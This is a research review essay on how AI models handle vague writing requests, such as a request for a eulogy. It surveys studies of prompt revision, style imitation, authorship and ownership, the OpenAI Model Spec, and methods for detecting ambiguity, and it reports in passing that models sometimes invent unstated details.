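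The experiment also tested the effect of earlier turns. On most measures, a model's first line resembled its own character's earlier lines more than the other character's, as a real speaker's line does, so the model wasn't copying everything in its context equally. In a chat about a eulogy, the equivalent would be a model that keeps its own manner across replies while the son keeps his, but the models in the experiment were continuing a script and had no user to help.

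There is little research on accommodation in newer models. Blevins describes a 2026 study in which Pengbo Chen, Huining Guan and Eui Jun Jeong analyzed 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o. They too found that the model accommodated more than its users did. The users' personal pronouns became more like the model's as the conversation went on, but other features of their writing did not. GPT-4o is well behind current models, and the WildChat conversations in Blevins's own study were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are older still.

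### Schooling needed to read the prompt and the reply

The best-known figure on how users' writing relates to models' replies comes from *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, January 2026), which covers somewhat newer models. Claude analysed a million conversations from one week of November 2025 and estimated, among other things, how many years of schooling a person would need to understand the user's prompts and how many to understand the replies. Appel and colleagues averaged these estimates for each country and each US state. The correlation between the two averages was 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 states, where 1 would mean that they rose together in a straight line.

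Appel and colleagues conclude that Claude tends to give sophisticated replies only to people who write sophisticated prompts. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* made a stronger claim, reporting the finding under the heading "Better prompts lead to better answers".

The correlation is not enough to support either statement, because it compares places, and people in different places ask about different things. The index's averages for two subjects show how much this could matter.

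| Subject | Years of schooling, prompts | Years of schooling, replies | Success rate, as judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing and debugging software | 13.8 | 13.8 | 61% |
| Managing personal life | 9.1 | 9.4 | 78% |

The average levels of prompts and replies can correlate perfectly across countries even if users' phrasing has no effect on the replies. Suppose people ask Claude only about software and personal matters, and it answers every software question at a level of 13.8 years and every personal one at 9.4, however the question is written. In a country where 80 per cent of requests concern software, prompts and replies both average 12.9 years. In a country where only 20 per cent do, prompts average 10.0 and replies 10.3. Every other mixture falls on the same straight line, so the correlation across countries is 1.

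According to the index, coursework makes up a larger share of Claude conversations in poorer countries, and personal matters make up a larger share in richer ones. Claude also rated both the prompts and the replies, so if it overrates the difficulty of technical subjects, it will do so in both sets of ratings and raise the correlation between them.

The years of schooling needed to read a text don't measure its quality either. A eulogy, for example, may be better if a nine-year-old grandchild can follow it. Claude judged the personal conversations successful more often than the software ones, even though the personal ones were much easier to read.

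Claude may well match its replies to its users' level. The figures are consistent with this, and the replies would presumably be less useful if they explained tax to everyone in the same terms. But averages for places like Denmark or Ohio can't show how a reply would change if one person wrote more formally. To find out from logs, researchers would have to compare differently worded requests for the same thing, such as requests for a eulogy from users in one country.

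### How people revise their story prompts

Logs are better at showing what people do when they aren't finished with a request. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, September 2026) searched the larger WildChat release for prompts asking for a story and found 275,635 in English, about one in nine of those searched. Their median length was 114 words, and the middle half ranged from 53 to 309.

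These people wrote prompts far more specific than "Write a story." But the researchers had first removed every prompt shorter than 20 words, so the median length of all the prompts must be lower. The median reply had 450 words, about four times as many as the median prompt. An imbalance like this would inflate a model's score in Blevins's formula.

To study revisions, Deshmukh and colleagues arranged similar prompts into trees:

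1. They grouped prompts whose openings had many three-word sequences in common. For two prompts to be linked, at least half of all the different sequences in the two openings had to appear in both.
2. Within each group, they put the prompts in order of time.
3. They connected each prompt to the earlier one that it most resembled.

A prompt and its revisions form a tree. If a user asks for a story about a bus driver, then changes the setting to Lagos, then goes back to the first version and makes the driver a woman, the first prompt is the root and the other two are separate branches. Half of the 24,291 trees had no more than three prompts, but the largest had 1,811.

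The researchers classified each edit by what it did and which of 14 parts of the prompt it affected. An edit could add, remove or change a detail, or extend the prompt with more story material. A model labelled 165,846 edits this way, and human checkers accepted 91 per cent of a sample of its labels. The table shows the parts edited most often, along with the setting, style and dialogue.

| What the edit affected | Add | Remove | Change | Extend | Share of all edits |
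|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 18,446 | 5,368 | 24,489 | 18,695 | 40.4% |
| Wording only, same content | 5,193 | 3,525 | 15,586 | 1 | 14.7% |
| A character's looks, personality or abilities | 11,673 | 2,891 | 8,899 | 188 | 14.3% |
| Instructions about the model's role or the format | 8,898 | 2,686 | 6,045 | 15 | 10.6% |
| Setting | 2,743 | 615 | 2,892 | 78 | 3.8% |
| Genre or style | 2,175 | 911 | 2,736 | 2 | 3.5% |
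| Dialogue | 1,876 | 613 | 3,084 | 109 | 3.4% |
| All 14 targets | 55,811 | 17,688 | 73,176 | 19,171 | 100% |

Users most often changed details, and they added them about three times as often as they removed them. They mostly revised what happens in the story and who is in it. Only 3.5 per cent of edits were to genre or style, including tone, and about 2 per cent were to characters' names. Users may have minded a model's favourite names less than researchers do, or they may have dealt with them another way, such as correcting the story by hand.

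A few very active people could have shaped these totals. The researchers traced the trees to 2,583 apparent users. The typical user had one tree, but one user had 5,560. The stories also differ greatly from eulogies, since 43.5 per cent of the story prompts contained sexual or fetish content or humour about bodies. Models refused about 23 per cent of such prompts, so some revisions were attempts to get round a refusal.

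In 94.2 per cent of cases, the revised prompt and the earlier version it most resembled were in different conversations. This is partly because the study looked for near-copies of a prompt, so it didn't count short follow-ups in the same chat, such as "make it about a cat". Still, many users went back to their own prompt and started again in a new conversation. The experiments with divided requests suggest that this helps by keeping a bad first draft out of the context.

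### Do the prompts become more specific?

Although additions far outnumber removals, Deshmukh and colleagues found no sign that prompts become more specific as users revise them. They studied 600 trees, one per user, that contained at least three revisions in a row, and compared the first prompt with the last one on the longest branch. They measured how distinctive each text's vocabulary was compared with that of other users' texts. This measure did not change for the prompts and rose only slightly for the stories.

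The measure doesn't quite capture what most people mean by "specific". A son who adds that his father drove the number 12 bus for thirty years and never took a day off sick has made his request much more specific, but all of those words are common. Prompts could therefore become much more detailed without scoring higher. The result still counts against the idea that persistent users gradually move towards a story unlike anyone else's.

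More distinctive prompts tended to produce more distinctive stories, with a correlation of 0.19 for the full stories and 0.35 for their first 100 words. Both correlations are modest, and a prompt's subject probably accounts for some of the connection. A request for a story about beekeeping monks will bring unusual words into the story however the user phrases it.

### What people ask for after the first draft

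*Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild* (Mysore, Das and colleagues, 2025) studied the messages users send after seeing a reply, which the story-prompt research left out. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort these follow-ups into types. Their data came from 250,000 English writing sessions on Bing Copilot and 68,000 from WildChat, in which users worked on emails, essays, stories, speeches and other texts. Every session had at least one follow-up, and the average was two.

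The most common follow-ups were restating or expanding the request, asking a question about the text, asking for more output, changing the style and adding content, each of which appeared in roughly 18 to 30 per cent of sessions. Explicit praise, complaints and pleasantries each appeared in only 1 to 5 per cent. A user who dislikes a draft is evidently more likely to write "make it less formal" than "this is bad". Researchers who search logs only for complaints will therefore miss most of the dissatisfaction, though they can't assume that every request for a change expresses it.

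The study's main claim is that seven patterns of behaviour explain 80 to 85 per cent of the variation between sessions. But most of these patterns each correspond to a single type of follow-up, and different types seldom occurred together, so the result does little to reveal hidden strategies. The links between types of follow-up and kinds of writing are more informative.

People who wanted something catchy, such as a product name or an email subject line, tended to ask for more options. One seller of handmade shoes, for example, got one subject line and asked for ten others. People writing scripts or inventing characters also asked for more, but usually because they were building a long text in stages. People working on cover letters and similar documents often asked what was missing or what readers would expect.

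Users often added content to letters, emails and speeches. When Mysore and colleagues read examples, they found that this was overwhelmingly because the draft lacked something only the user was likely to know, such as a personal story. This is the best evidence in the logs about requests like the one for a funeral speech. It suggests that many people send a short request first and add personal details, such as the father's bus or his dislike of church, once they have seen a draft without them. Users writing fiction also added plot, but they could make it up.

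The study excluded sessions with only one user message, so it can't show how often a first draft was good enough. Those sessions include users who copied the draft and left as well as users who gave up.

### Do people find out what they want from the draft?

Holter and colleagues suggested that people sometimes discover their criteria only when they see them applied. If so, a default draft might be useful even when it is wrong, because it gives the user something to react to. The logs fit this idea, but each of the common follow-ups has other explanations.

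When a son who has asked for a funeral speech adds that his father drove a bus, he is stating something he already knew, and has learned at most that he needed to say it. When he asks for ten more opening lines, he may be looking for one he can't describe, or he may like having a choice. A request to make the speech less solemn comes closest to showing that he has discovered what he wants, but he may have wanted a light speech from the start and thought that "something for my father's funeral" left room for one.

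Users may also revise story prompts because they enjoy seeing variations. One example edit from Deshmukh and colleagues replaces a video game character with the Norse god Thor in a contest against Pikachu. The user may have been happy with the first fight and wanted to see another. Earlier work on WildChat by some of the same researchers describes users who ask for endless variations on a story. If revision is part of the fun, a long tree is no sign that the early versions failed, and there's no reason for the prompts to become steadily more specific.

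*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examined the opening messages of about 140,000 WildChat conversations by 7,955 apparent users, separating what each person asked for from the phrases used to ask for it. Users settled on a small set of phrases within a handful of conversations and reused them for very different tasks. If people learned lasting preferences from drafts, they might state them at the start of later conversations, and their opening messages would keep changing.

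Copilot users also changed little. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual users' messages became only 6 to 10 per cent more complex over six months, measured mainly by sentence length. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large and were present from early on, so heavy users seem mostly to have started with different habits rather than developed them through practice.

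Zhu and colleagues found that when WildChat users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again, perhaps because they were finding out what the new model could do.

This evidence counts against the idea that users steadily learn how to word requests. It is much less informative about whether a draft helps someone decide what a particular text should be like. Someone who has begun every request with "please write me" for two years can still realise, halfway through a draft eulogy, that a joke should be cut. Most people also write very few eulogies, so they would have little chance to use what they had learned.

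The log of that conversation would show the son deleting the joke, but not whether he had always been against jokes or had asked for one and changed his mind when he imagined his mother hearing it. To find out, a researcher would have to ask him what he wanted before he saw the draft, and again afterwards.

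## Studies of personal writing

Few researchers have asked people what they wanted both before and after they saw a draft. Several researchers have compared what people write on their own with what a model writes for them, or asked people whether a text still feels like theirs after an AI helped with it. None of their studies used a eulogy, but the closest used application essays, thank-you letters and short pieces about food and festivals, which also depend on one person's facts and should sound like that person.

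### Admission essays

American universities ask applicants for personal essays and also know a good deal about who wrote each one. This makes the essays useful for testing whether a model can write as a particular person would.

*Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2025) compared essays by about 30,000 applicants with essays by eight models. The models wrote one set from the essay question alone and another from a prompt that also gave details of the applicant's identity, such as sex, race and whether their parents had been to college. Both sets differed clearly from the applicants' essays in vocabulary and sentences. The added details hardly brought the models' writing closer to that of people in the named group, and the two generated sets resembled each other more than either resembled the human essays.

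However, these details only placed applicants in categories. Knowing that an applicant is a woman from rural Texas doesn't tell a model what has happened to her, so the result doesn't show how a page of her memories would affect what the model writes. Lee and colleagues also didn't give the models samples of the applicants' writing.

Models' default style resembles the writing of some applicants more than others. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) trained programs to guess facts about applicants from their essays, then ran the programs on essays by models. About half of the real applicants had college-educated parents, but the programs put 74 to 90 per cent of the generated essays in that group, depending on the model. They also classed most of the generated essays as the work of private-school pupils, although 85 per cent of the real applicants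 had gone to public schools. The programs may simply associate polished writing with wealth. But the generated essays did not resemble those of privileged applicants in every way, since most essays by GPT-3.5 and two other models looked like the work of pupils with below-average grades.

At least some of the ideas that models leave out are worth keeping. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested the quality of such ideas by measuring how far about 8,700 applicants' essays were from the usual ideas in essays by GPT-5-mini. For each standard deviation of distance, an automatic scorer rated an essay about a third of a standard deviation more creative. Greater distance was also weakly associated with higher test scores and college grades.

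### Indian and American writers

A model can also change a text that people are writing themselves. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 Indian and 58 American participants write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, got suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

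| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American texts (embeddings) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Program's accuracy at telling the two groups apart | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, leave emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Average time per text, Indian participants | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per text, American participants | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |

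Two groups that take suggestions from the same model will write more alike whatever the model's leanings. To measure how far each group moved towards the other, Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones. Similarity rose by 0.22 standard deviations when only the Indians had suggestions, and by 0.12 when only the Americans did. Both effects are small, and their statistical significance is overstated because the analysis treated thousands of pairs of texts by 118 people as independent.

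The emails are the best evidence that style changed as well as subject matter, because requests for leave rarely mention things like national dishes. The program classified 60 per cent of the assisted emails correctly, compared with the 55 per cent it would have got right by always guessing "Indian", so there were few differences left for it to detect.

The model always suggested pizza or sushi first for a food and Christmas first for a festival. These suggestions only slightly affected what people chose. Three of the 36 Indians who received suggestions wrote about sushi, compared with none of the 24 who didn't, and the share who chose Christmas barely changed.

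The descriptions of Indian subjects changed more. One participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. Another, with suggestions, also mentioned lamps, but added family gatherings, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". A description of biryani written without suggestions mentioned the Malabar style, lemon pickle and date chutney, while one written with suggestions mentioned "rich flavors and spices". Agarwal and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often suggestions made descriptions vaguer. A writer might accept the vaguer versions because nothing in them is false. A eulogy could lose detail in the same way if the son accepts "he loved his garden" where he would have written about the leeks.

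### Giving a model samples of someone's writing

Categories such as sex or home town don't convey a person's style, so it might work better to show the model some of their writing. Wang, Tripto and colleagues tried this with 400 everyday authors in *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025). Each model received five texts by one author and a summary of a sixth, and had to write the sixth in the author's style. A program trained on the authors' real texts then picked the five most likely authors of the model's text. The table shows how often the right author was among those five, for real texts and for texts by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

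| Kind of writing | Number of authors | Real texts | Gemini, no samples | Gemini, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 50 | 94.9% | 87.7% | 92.2% |
| Emails | 150 | 79.8% | 28.9% | 59.6% |
| Forum posts | 100 | 89.7% | 19.1% | 35.6% |
| Blogs | 100 | 95.5% | 19.6% | 44.3% |

Gemini's high score for news comes mostly from subject matter rather than imitation. It scored nearly as high without samples of the journalist's writing, because reporters keep to their own subjects and the summary reveals the subject. Samples helped most with emails, raising the score by 31 points. They also helped with blogs and forum posts, but Gemini's scores there remained far below those of the real texts.

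Two samples worked about as well as ten. Samples on the same topic as the new text worked less well. For emails, they lowered the average for three models from 69 to 36 per cent, perhaps because texts on one topic show fewer of a person's habits. When the researchers also supplied up to 50 words from the opening of the real text, a commercial detector classed the rest as human more often. For blog posts, the share classed as human rose from 9 to 22 per cent. The son might therefore try writing the first two sentences of the eulogy himself.

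These results come from old models, and Wang and colleagues did not have people judge the imitations on a large scale. They also matched the samples to the task, using emails to imitate emails. Few people have past eulogies to use as samples, so the son would have to supply emails or a diary entry, and his style in those may not carry over to a speech.

### Describing a style or showing it

A user can describe their style to a model, or have a model write the description, instead of pasting in samples. *PersonalBench* (2026), which tests such methods, includes prompts for both samples and descriptions. In the first, the model sees five posts and must match the author's sentence structure, vocabulary, punctuation and tone. In the second, the model acts as a forensic linguist and writes a profile of the author, including typical phrases, then writes the new post from the profile alone.

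*Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) tested samples, profiles and two other methods for imitating 50 bloggers, with 250 generated posts per method. By a standard measure of authorship, posts by different people were more similar to each other than any method's imitations were to the real author's posts. The choice between samples and a profile seems to matter less than the gap between human writing and the model's.

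Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, got better results from descriptions of style. They trained a program to turn a numerical representation of a text's style into instructions. Its training data was 1.8 million texts that models had written to match features from a list of 1,010, such as "Use short, punchy words". When a model followed the program's instructions, its output was 26 per cent closer in style to human-written target texts than when it worked directly from the targets.

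A user's own description might not beat samples, though, because the instructions came from a specially trained program, and the score was a distance between the same sort of numbers that the program started from. Kim and Jurgens warn that descriptions by ordinary models often miss nuances or contain errors. Users can still take a hint from their map of styles, where the models' default lay near texts written to the instruction "Use professional language only" and human answers lay near the short, punchy texts.

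A profile can also make a person's writing seem more consistent than it is. In *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026), a profile of one music reviewer correctly predicted the sign-off and the habit of comparing a song with earlier versions. It also listed a fractional star rating, which the reviewer left out of that review, so a model following the profile would have added one. Writing samples can show that a person follows a habit only some of the time, but their subject matter may leak into the new text.

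*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) found no sign that a model picks up users' style from how they word the facts they supply. Participants wrote bullet points with details for texts such as an apology letter, and a model turned them into drafts. Drafts for the same person were no more alike in style than drafts for different people. The model wasn't told to copy anyone's style, and the test could have missed a small effect. Still, users who provide no writing samples or description of their style have little reason to expect it to carry over from their notes.

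### Does it still feel like mine?

A text can be accurate and well written without feeling like the writer's own. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, had 176 people write an email without help, a project proposal with suggestions from GPT-4o, and a cover letter with suggestions from the same model posing as a writing coach. After each task, participants rated their sense of ownership from 1 to 7. Ratings were 1.03 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email. Some of the difference may come from genre rather than AI, since the unaided text was always the email and people may feel less attached to proposals anyway.

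The test of personal style was better designed. A random half of the participants supplied a sample of their writing, and GPT-4o identified five characteristics in it to guide its suggestions. These participants rated their ownership 0.43 points higher than the other half did, and they used more of the suggested text. But supplying a sample may itself make people feel more involved, and Zhang and colleagues would have needed a third group whose samples went unused to rule that out.

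Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, studied more personal texts. Their 401 participants spent at least 15 minutes writing either a thank-you letter or a private reflection on what they were grateful for. Half got questions from GPT-4o, such as how a friendship had affected a hobby, when they stopped typing for 20 seconds. The others got suggested wording after a pause of about one second. One person who had typed "Dear Baba, I just wanted to start off by saying" was offered "thank you for always being there for me."

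People who got questions placed ownership closer to "me" on a slider from "me" to "AI". But the kind of help accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation, and the difference was not significant among the letters alone. The kind of help also made no significant difference when participants rated how much the text felt like their own. Those who accepted more of the suggested wording felt less ownership and control, but they may have had less to say in the first place.

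The people who were given wording found the system easier to use, and their mood improved more. This is some evidence against the view that a model should only ask questions. Bui and colleagues did not include a group without AI, so they can't say whether either kind of help was better than none.

Readers also care whether a message is the sender's own. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), which included messages of thanks and apology, found that people treat a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one reader of a partly AI-written letter of encouragement had only wanted a few words "in their own voice". The researchers told these readers about the AI, whereas mourners usually wouldn't know about it unless the speech sounded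 wrong.

### Three versions of the funeral request

Suppose the son tries three prompts, each adding to the one before:

1. "Write something for my father's funeral."
2. "He drove the number 12 bus for thirty years and couldn't stand church. I'll be reading it to family and some people from the depot."
3. "Here's a page from an email I wrote to my sister. Write it the way I write."

| Version | Gaps it closes | What the model may still invent | Evidence for the gain |
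|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The occasion only | Almost anything, if it doesn't leave blanks | None to expect |
| 2 | His job and dislike of church, the audience, and that this is a speech | Stories and habits that fit a bus driver | Logs show that users add such facts; no test of the audience |
| 3 | Some of the son's manner | The same, plus details borrowed from the email | Tests on emails and cover letters, none on speeches |

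With the first version, the son will at least notice if the model gets his father's name wrong.

Specific details make a better speech possible, because a model can't mention the number 12 bus until someone tells it about the bus. Mysore and colleagues found that people often add this kind of detail after seeing a first draft, so including it at the start may save a round of corrections. Naming the audience might also improve the speech, but this is a guess.

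A five-minute speech has about 650 words, though, and these two facts might fill fifty. The model may fill the rest with passengers he greeted by name or a day he drove through the snow. As with the invented hymns, nothing would mark these details as guesses, and the people from the depot would know if any were false. None of the studies above counted how often models do this.

The son can't count on spotting them either. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write cover letters with an assistant whose suggestions sometimes contained planted language errors. People who had watched a video about how the assistant worked understood it better than those who had only learned how to use it, but their letters contained more errors. An eight-person pilot had suggested the opposite, and the study tested language errors, not invented details like the snowstorm.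 Still, even if the son knows that models make things up, he has to check the speech line by line.

The third version addresses his voice. The email gains in Wang and colleagues' study suggest that the speech will sound somewhat more like him, and the ownership ratings suggest that he may feel better about reading it. But if the email is about a caravan holiday, it adds nothing about his father, and the model may mention the caravan in the speech. A page about his father would be better. Samples on the same topic did lead to poorer imitation, but the son needs true stories even more than his own phrasing, and each one leaves less for the model to fill in.

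### When the usual text is good enough

Many people don't want their writing to be distinctive. Condolence cards have said much the same thing for generations, and recipients don't think less of them for it. A son who has never spoken in public may want a conventional eulogy, and be grateful that he didn't have to write it in the week his father died. The model's default style helps him, and asking for samples of his writing would give him one more thing to do.

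AI suggestions saved time for both Indians and Americans. Zhang and colleagues found that the suggestions made writing feel about 0.9 points less demanding on a seven-point scale, with little loss of quality. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. By 2025, 56 per cent of applicants had sent at least one essay that a detector classed as mainly AI-written, although the programme forbade it. Essay quality rose after ChatGPT appeared, especially in grammar, style and clarity, and international applicants improved the most.

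Using AI seems to have hurt the same applicants' chances of admission. In the 2023 and 2024 admission rounds, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission, after adjustment for about 400 other features of the application. Among essays of equal quality, the estimate was 2.6 points. Isley and colleagues can't rule out that other differences between the applicants explain this, but they also tested five admissions officers. Given one AI-written and one human-written essay, the officers would have correctly identified the AI-written one about 70 per cent of the time, and they gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written.

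A conventional eulogy is much safer than a conventional application essay, provided that its facts are right. Mourners hear only one speech and don't have to choose between people, as admissions officers do when they read hundreds of essays, and this programme had also banned AI. The default is harder to justify in a thank-you letter or an apology, where the reader may take the wording as a sign of how much the writer cared.

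The default also suits some users better than others. The Indian participants accepted more suggestions than the Americans, but they also had to correct suggestions in more of their texts. If the son's family expects the eldest child to recite the names of the dead man's parents and village, a standard English eulogy will follow the wrong conventions, and a bare request doesn't give the model that information.

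## Asking, assuming or offering versions

A model asked to "Write something for my father's funeral" can ask what the father was like, or guess and write a speech. It can also write a eulogy, a poem and a prayer, and let the user choose. If it guesses, it can say so, for example in a note under the draft explaining that it assumed a religious service and made up a story about the father. The best response depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do and whether the model detects that it is guessing.

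### What OpenAI tells its models

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is a public set of rules for how OpenAI's models should behave. The version of 27 October 2025 lists misunderstanding a task among the main risks and gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. To avoid this, a model should identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

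That leaves a lot to judgement, and the rule about questions has little authority. OpenAI ranks instructions at five levels, and even hints from the user can override those at the lowest level, called guidelines. For example, someone who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" as a guideline in the February 2025 version. A user who is obviously in a hurry could therefore presumably turn off the questions without saying so.

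If the user states no preference, a model should follow its defaults, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the assistant's "best guess". Defaults for tone and style can change with the context, but only an explicit instruction should override the default of truthfulness. So if a son casually asks for a eulogy, the model may adjust its tone but shouldn't make up facts. A request for a story does permit made-up facts, but a eulogy is less clear because a model might treat it as creative writing while the son expects the truth.

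Sometimes a model can't ask a question or offer versions. A company that builds an app on an OpenAI model can set rules that outrank the user's wishes. In one of OpenAI's test cases, the company has told the model to always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three romantic haiku to choose from. The correct response is one haiku. Some apps also pass a model's output straight to another program, and OpenAI points out that the model can't tell whether a person will read it, so a question might go unanswered.

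OpenAI says its models don't yet follow these instructions perfectly. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how often they do. They wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 rules and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the replies. GPT-4o followed the rules in 72 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent and GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking these totals too seriously, because they don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it matters in real use. The test also averages fewer than three conversations per rule, so it can't show much about any single rule, such as the one on clarifying questions.

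OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions of the Spec, on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. Neither entry mentions a change to the rule on questions, though both include unspecified small edits. The notes also describe a feature close to guessing openly. Since March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking has been able to show a plan before it answers, so that the user can correct the model while it works. This would help the son if the plan described "a religious eulogy of five minutes", but not if it described "a warm eulogy" and the hymns appeared only in the draft.

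### The same wrong answer ten times

A model can ask about a gap in a request only if something detects it. One popular method sends the same request to the model several times and compares the replies. If they differ in substance, a program treats the request as unclear and has the model ask a question.

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, July 2026) tested this idea on requests for computer code. Code is useful here because researchers can run two programs on the same input and see whether they behave differently, while two eulogies are much harder to compare.

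In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to write a function that finds the maximum value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and words. It repeatedly wrote a function that returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests required the largest whole number. Given the list 12, 15.5 and "bus", the model's function would return 15.5, while the tests would require 12. Many people would probably agree with the model, though the study didn't have people try the tasks. Still, the description allowed both readings, and the repeated answers didn't show that it was ambiguous.

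Richter and Papadakis had three models attempt each task ten times, at a temperature of 0.8. They counted the cases in which all ten programs behaved identically on the test inputs and were wrong. They used three standard collections of tasks, first with the original descriptions and then with versions that other researchers had deliberately made unclear. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 mini.

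| Tasks | Same wrong behaviour, original descriptions | Same wrong behaviour, unclear descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short functions) | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| MBPP (beginners' problems) | 11.1% | 23.0% if ambiguous, 32.3% if incomplete, 49.7% if contradictory |
| LiveCodeBench (competition problems) | 32.4% | 31.9% |

Across the three models, the rates for the original descriptions were about 3 per cent on HumanEval, 10 to 16 per cent on MBPP and 18 to 32 per cent on LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench figure is poor evidence of misreading, because competition problems are hard and a model may interpret one correctly but still fail to solve it. Making these descriptions less clear also hardly changed the rate. The MBPP results are stronger evidence because the tasks are easy and the rate rose sharply when the descriptions became unclear.

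Unclear descriptions did make the programs more varied on average, so comparing replies has some use. When replies differ, something is probably uncertain, but there can be uncertainty even when they agree.

Ten attempts are also fewer than they seem. Suppose a model would choose a different reading with probability ε. The chance that *k* replies in a row all miss it is (1 − ε)^k. To bring this chance down to δ, we need

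k = log(δ) / log(1 − ε)

rounded up to a whole number. If we want at most a 5 per cent chance of missing a reading that the model chooses 5 per cent of the time, both ε and δ are 0.05. The formula gives 58.4, so we need 59 replies. With only ten, we would miss such a reading about 60 per cent of the time. To catch a reading with a probability of 1 per cent, we would need 299. Richter and Papadakis round this to 300 and estimate that it would cost over $391 to run Claude Sonnet 4.5 that many times on the 378 MBPP tasks, compared with $1.30 for one attempt at each.

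But if a model would never interpret a request as asking for the largest whole number, repeating the request won't reveal that reading. Identical answers therefore don't show that a request was clear, just as fifty-nine eulogies that all praise a man's faith aren't evidence that he was religious.

This also limits the questions the method can produce. Richter and Papadakis had GPT-4.1 mini ask a question whenever its programs disagreed. A second model, which had access to the intended task, answered each question, and this continued until the programs agreed.

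| Unclear tasks | Correct without questions | Correct with questions | Correct with the original description |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% |

The questions helped, and in one case they recovered almost all of the loss, but on MBPP a large part of the loss, and sometimes most of it, remained. In some tasks the programs all agreed on a wrong answer from the start, so the model asked nothing. In others, two wrong programs differed over a minor point and the model asked about that. With a eulogy, if five drafts all mentioned hymns and differed only in whether they ended with a poem, the model might ask the son about the poem but not about the hymns.

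### Listing the readings

A model can also give several interpretations of a request in one reply. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to do this for database searches and questions about a passage of text. One request was for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget might apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers, so a good reply states both interpretations and gives a search for each.

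They used reinforcement learning, with a score that depended on whether the question was ambiguous:

- For an ambiguous question, it was recall, the number of correct answers the model found divided by the number that exist.
- For a clear question, it was precision, the number of correct answers divided by the number the model gave.

Suppose an ambiguous question has three correct answers, and the model gives two of them plus a wrong one. Its recall is 2/3. If it answers a clear question correctly but adds three needless alternatives, its precision is 1/4. For answers in ordinary prose, the researchers also gave partial credit according to how many words matched.

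The training data needed only the correct answers, not written explanations of each reading. Such data is cheaper to collect because people who interpret a question differently will give different answers without being asked to. The table compares the trained model with models that were only instructed to list readings.

| Model | All correct answers found, ambiguous questions (passages / databases) | Precision, clear questions (passages / databases) |
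|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, instructed | 45.5% / 3.8% | 40.6% / 18.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, instructed | 45.5% / 18.3% | 42.1% / 57.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained | 61.0% / 74.1% | 40.7% / 74.7% |

Training a small model therefore helped more than using a model almost 60 times its size. But on clear questions about passages, the trained model still gave as many needless answers as before. This may be partly because the first reward did not penalize extra readings on ambiguous questions, and Saparina and Lapata used three ambiguous questions for every clear one. They argue that when safety is at stake, giving needless readings is better than guessing wrong without saying so, though a user who asked a simple question may find the extra readings tiresome.

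Three annotators also looked at 172 pairs of a reading and an answer, and judged whether the reading fitted the answer, whether or not the answer was correct. It did in 90.0 per cent of judgements for passages and 91.7 per cent for databases. This matters because a mislabelled list would be worse than no list. But the annotators didn't say whether they would rather have a list, a question or a single answer.

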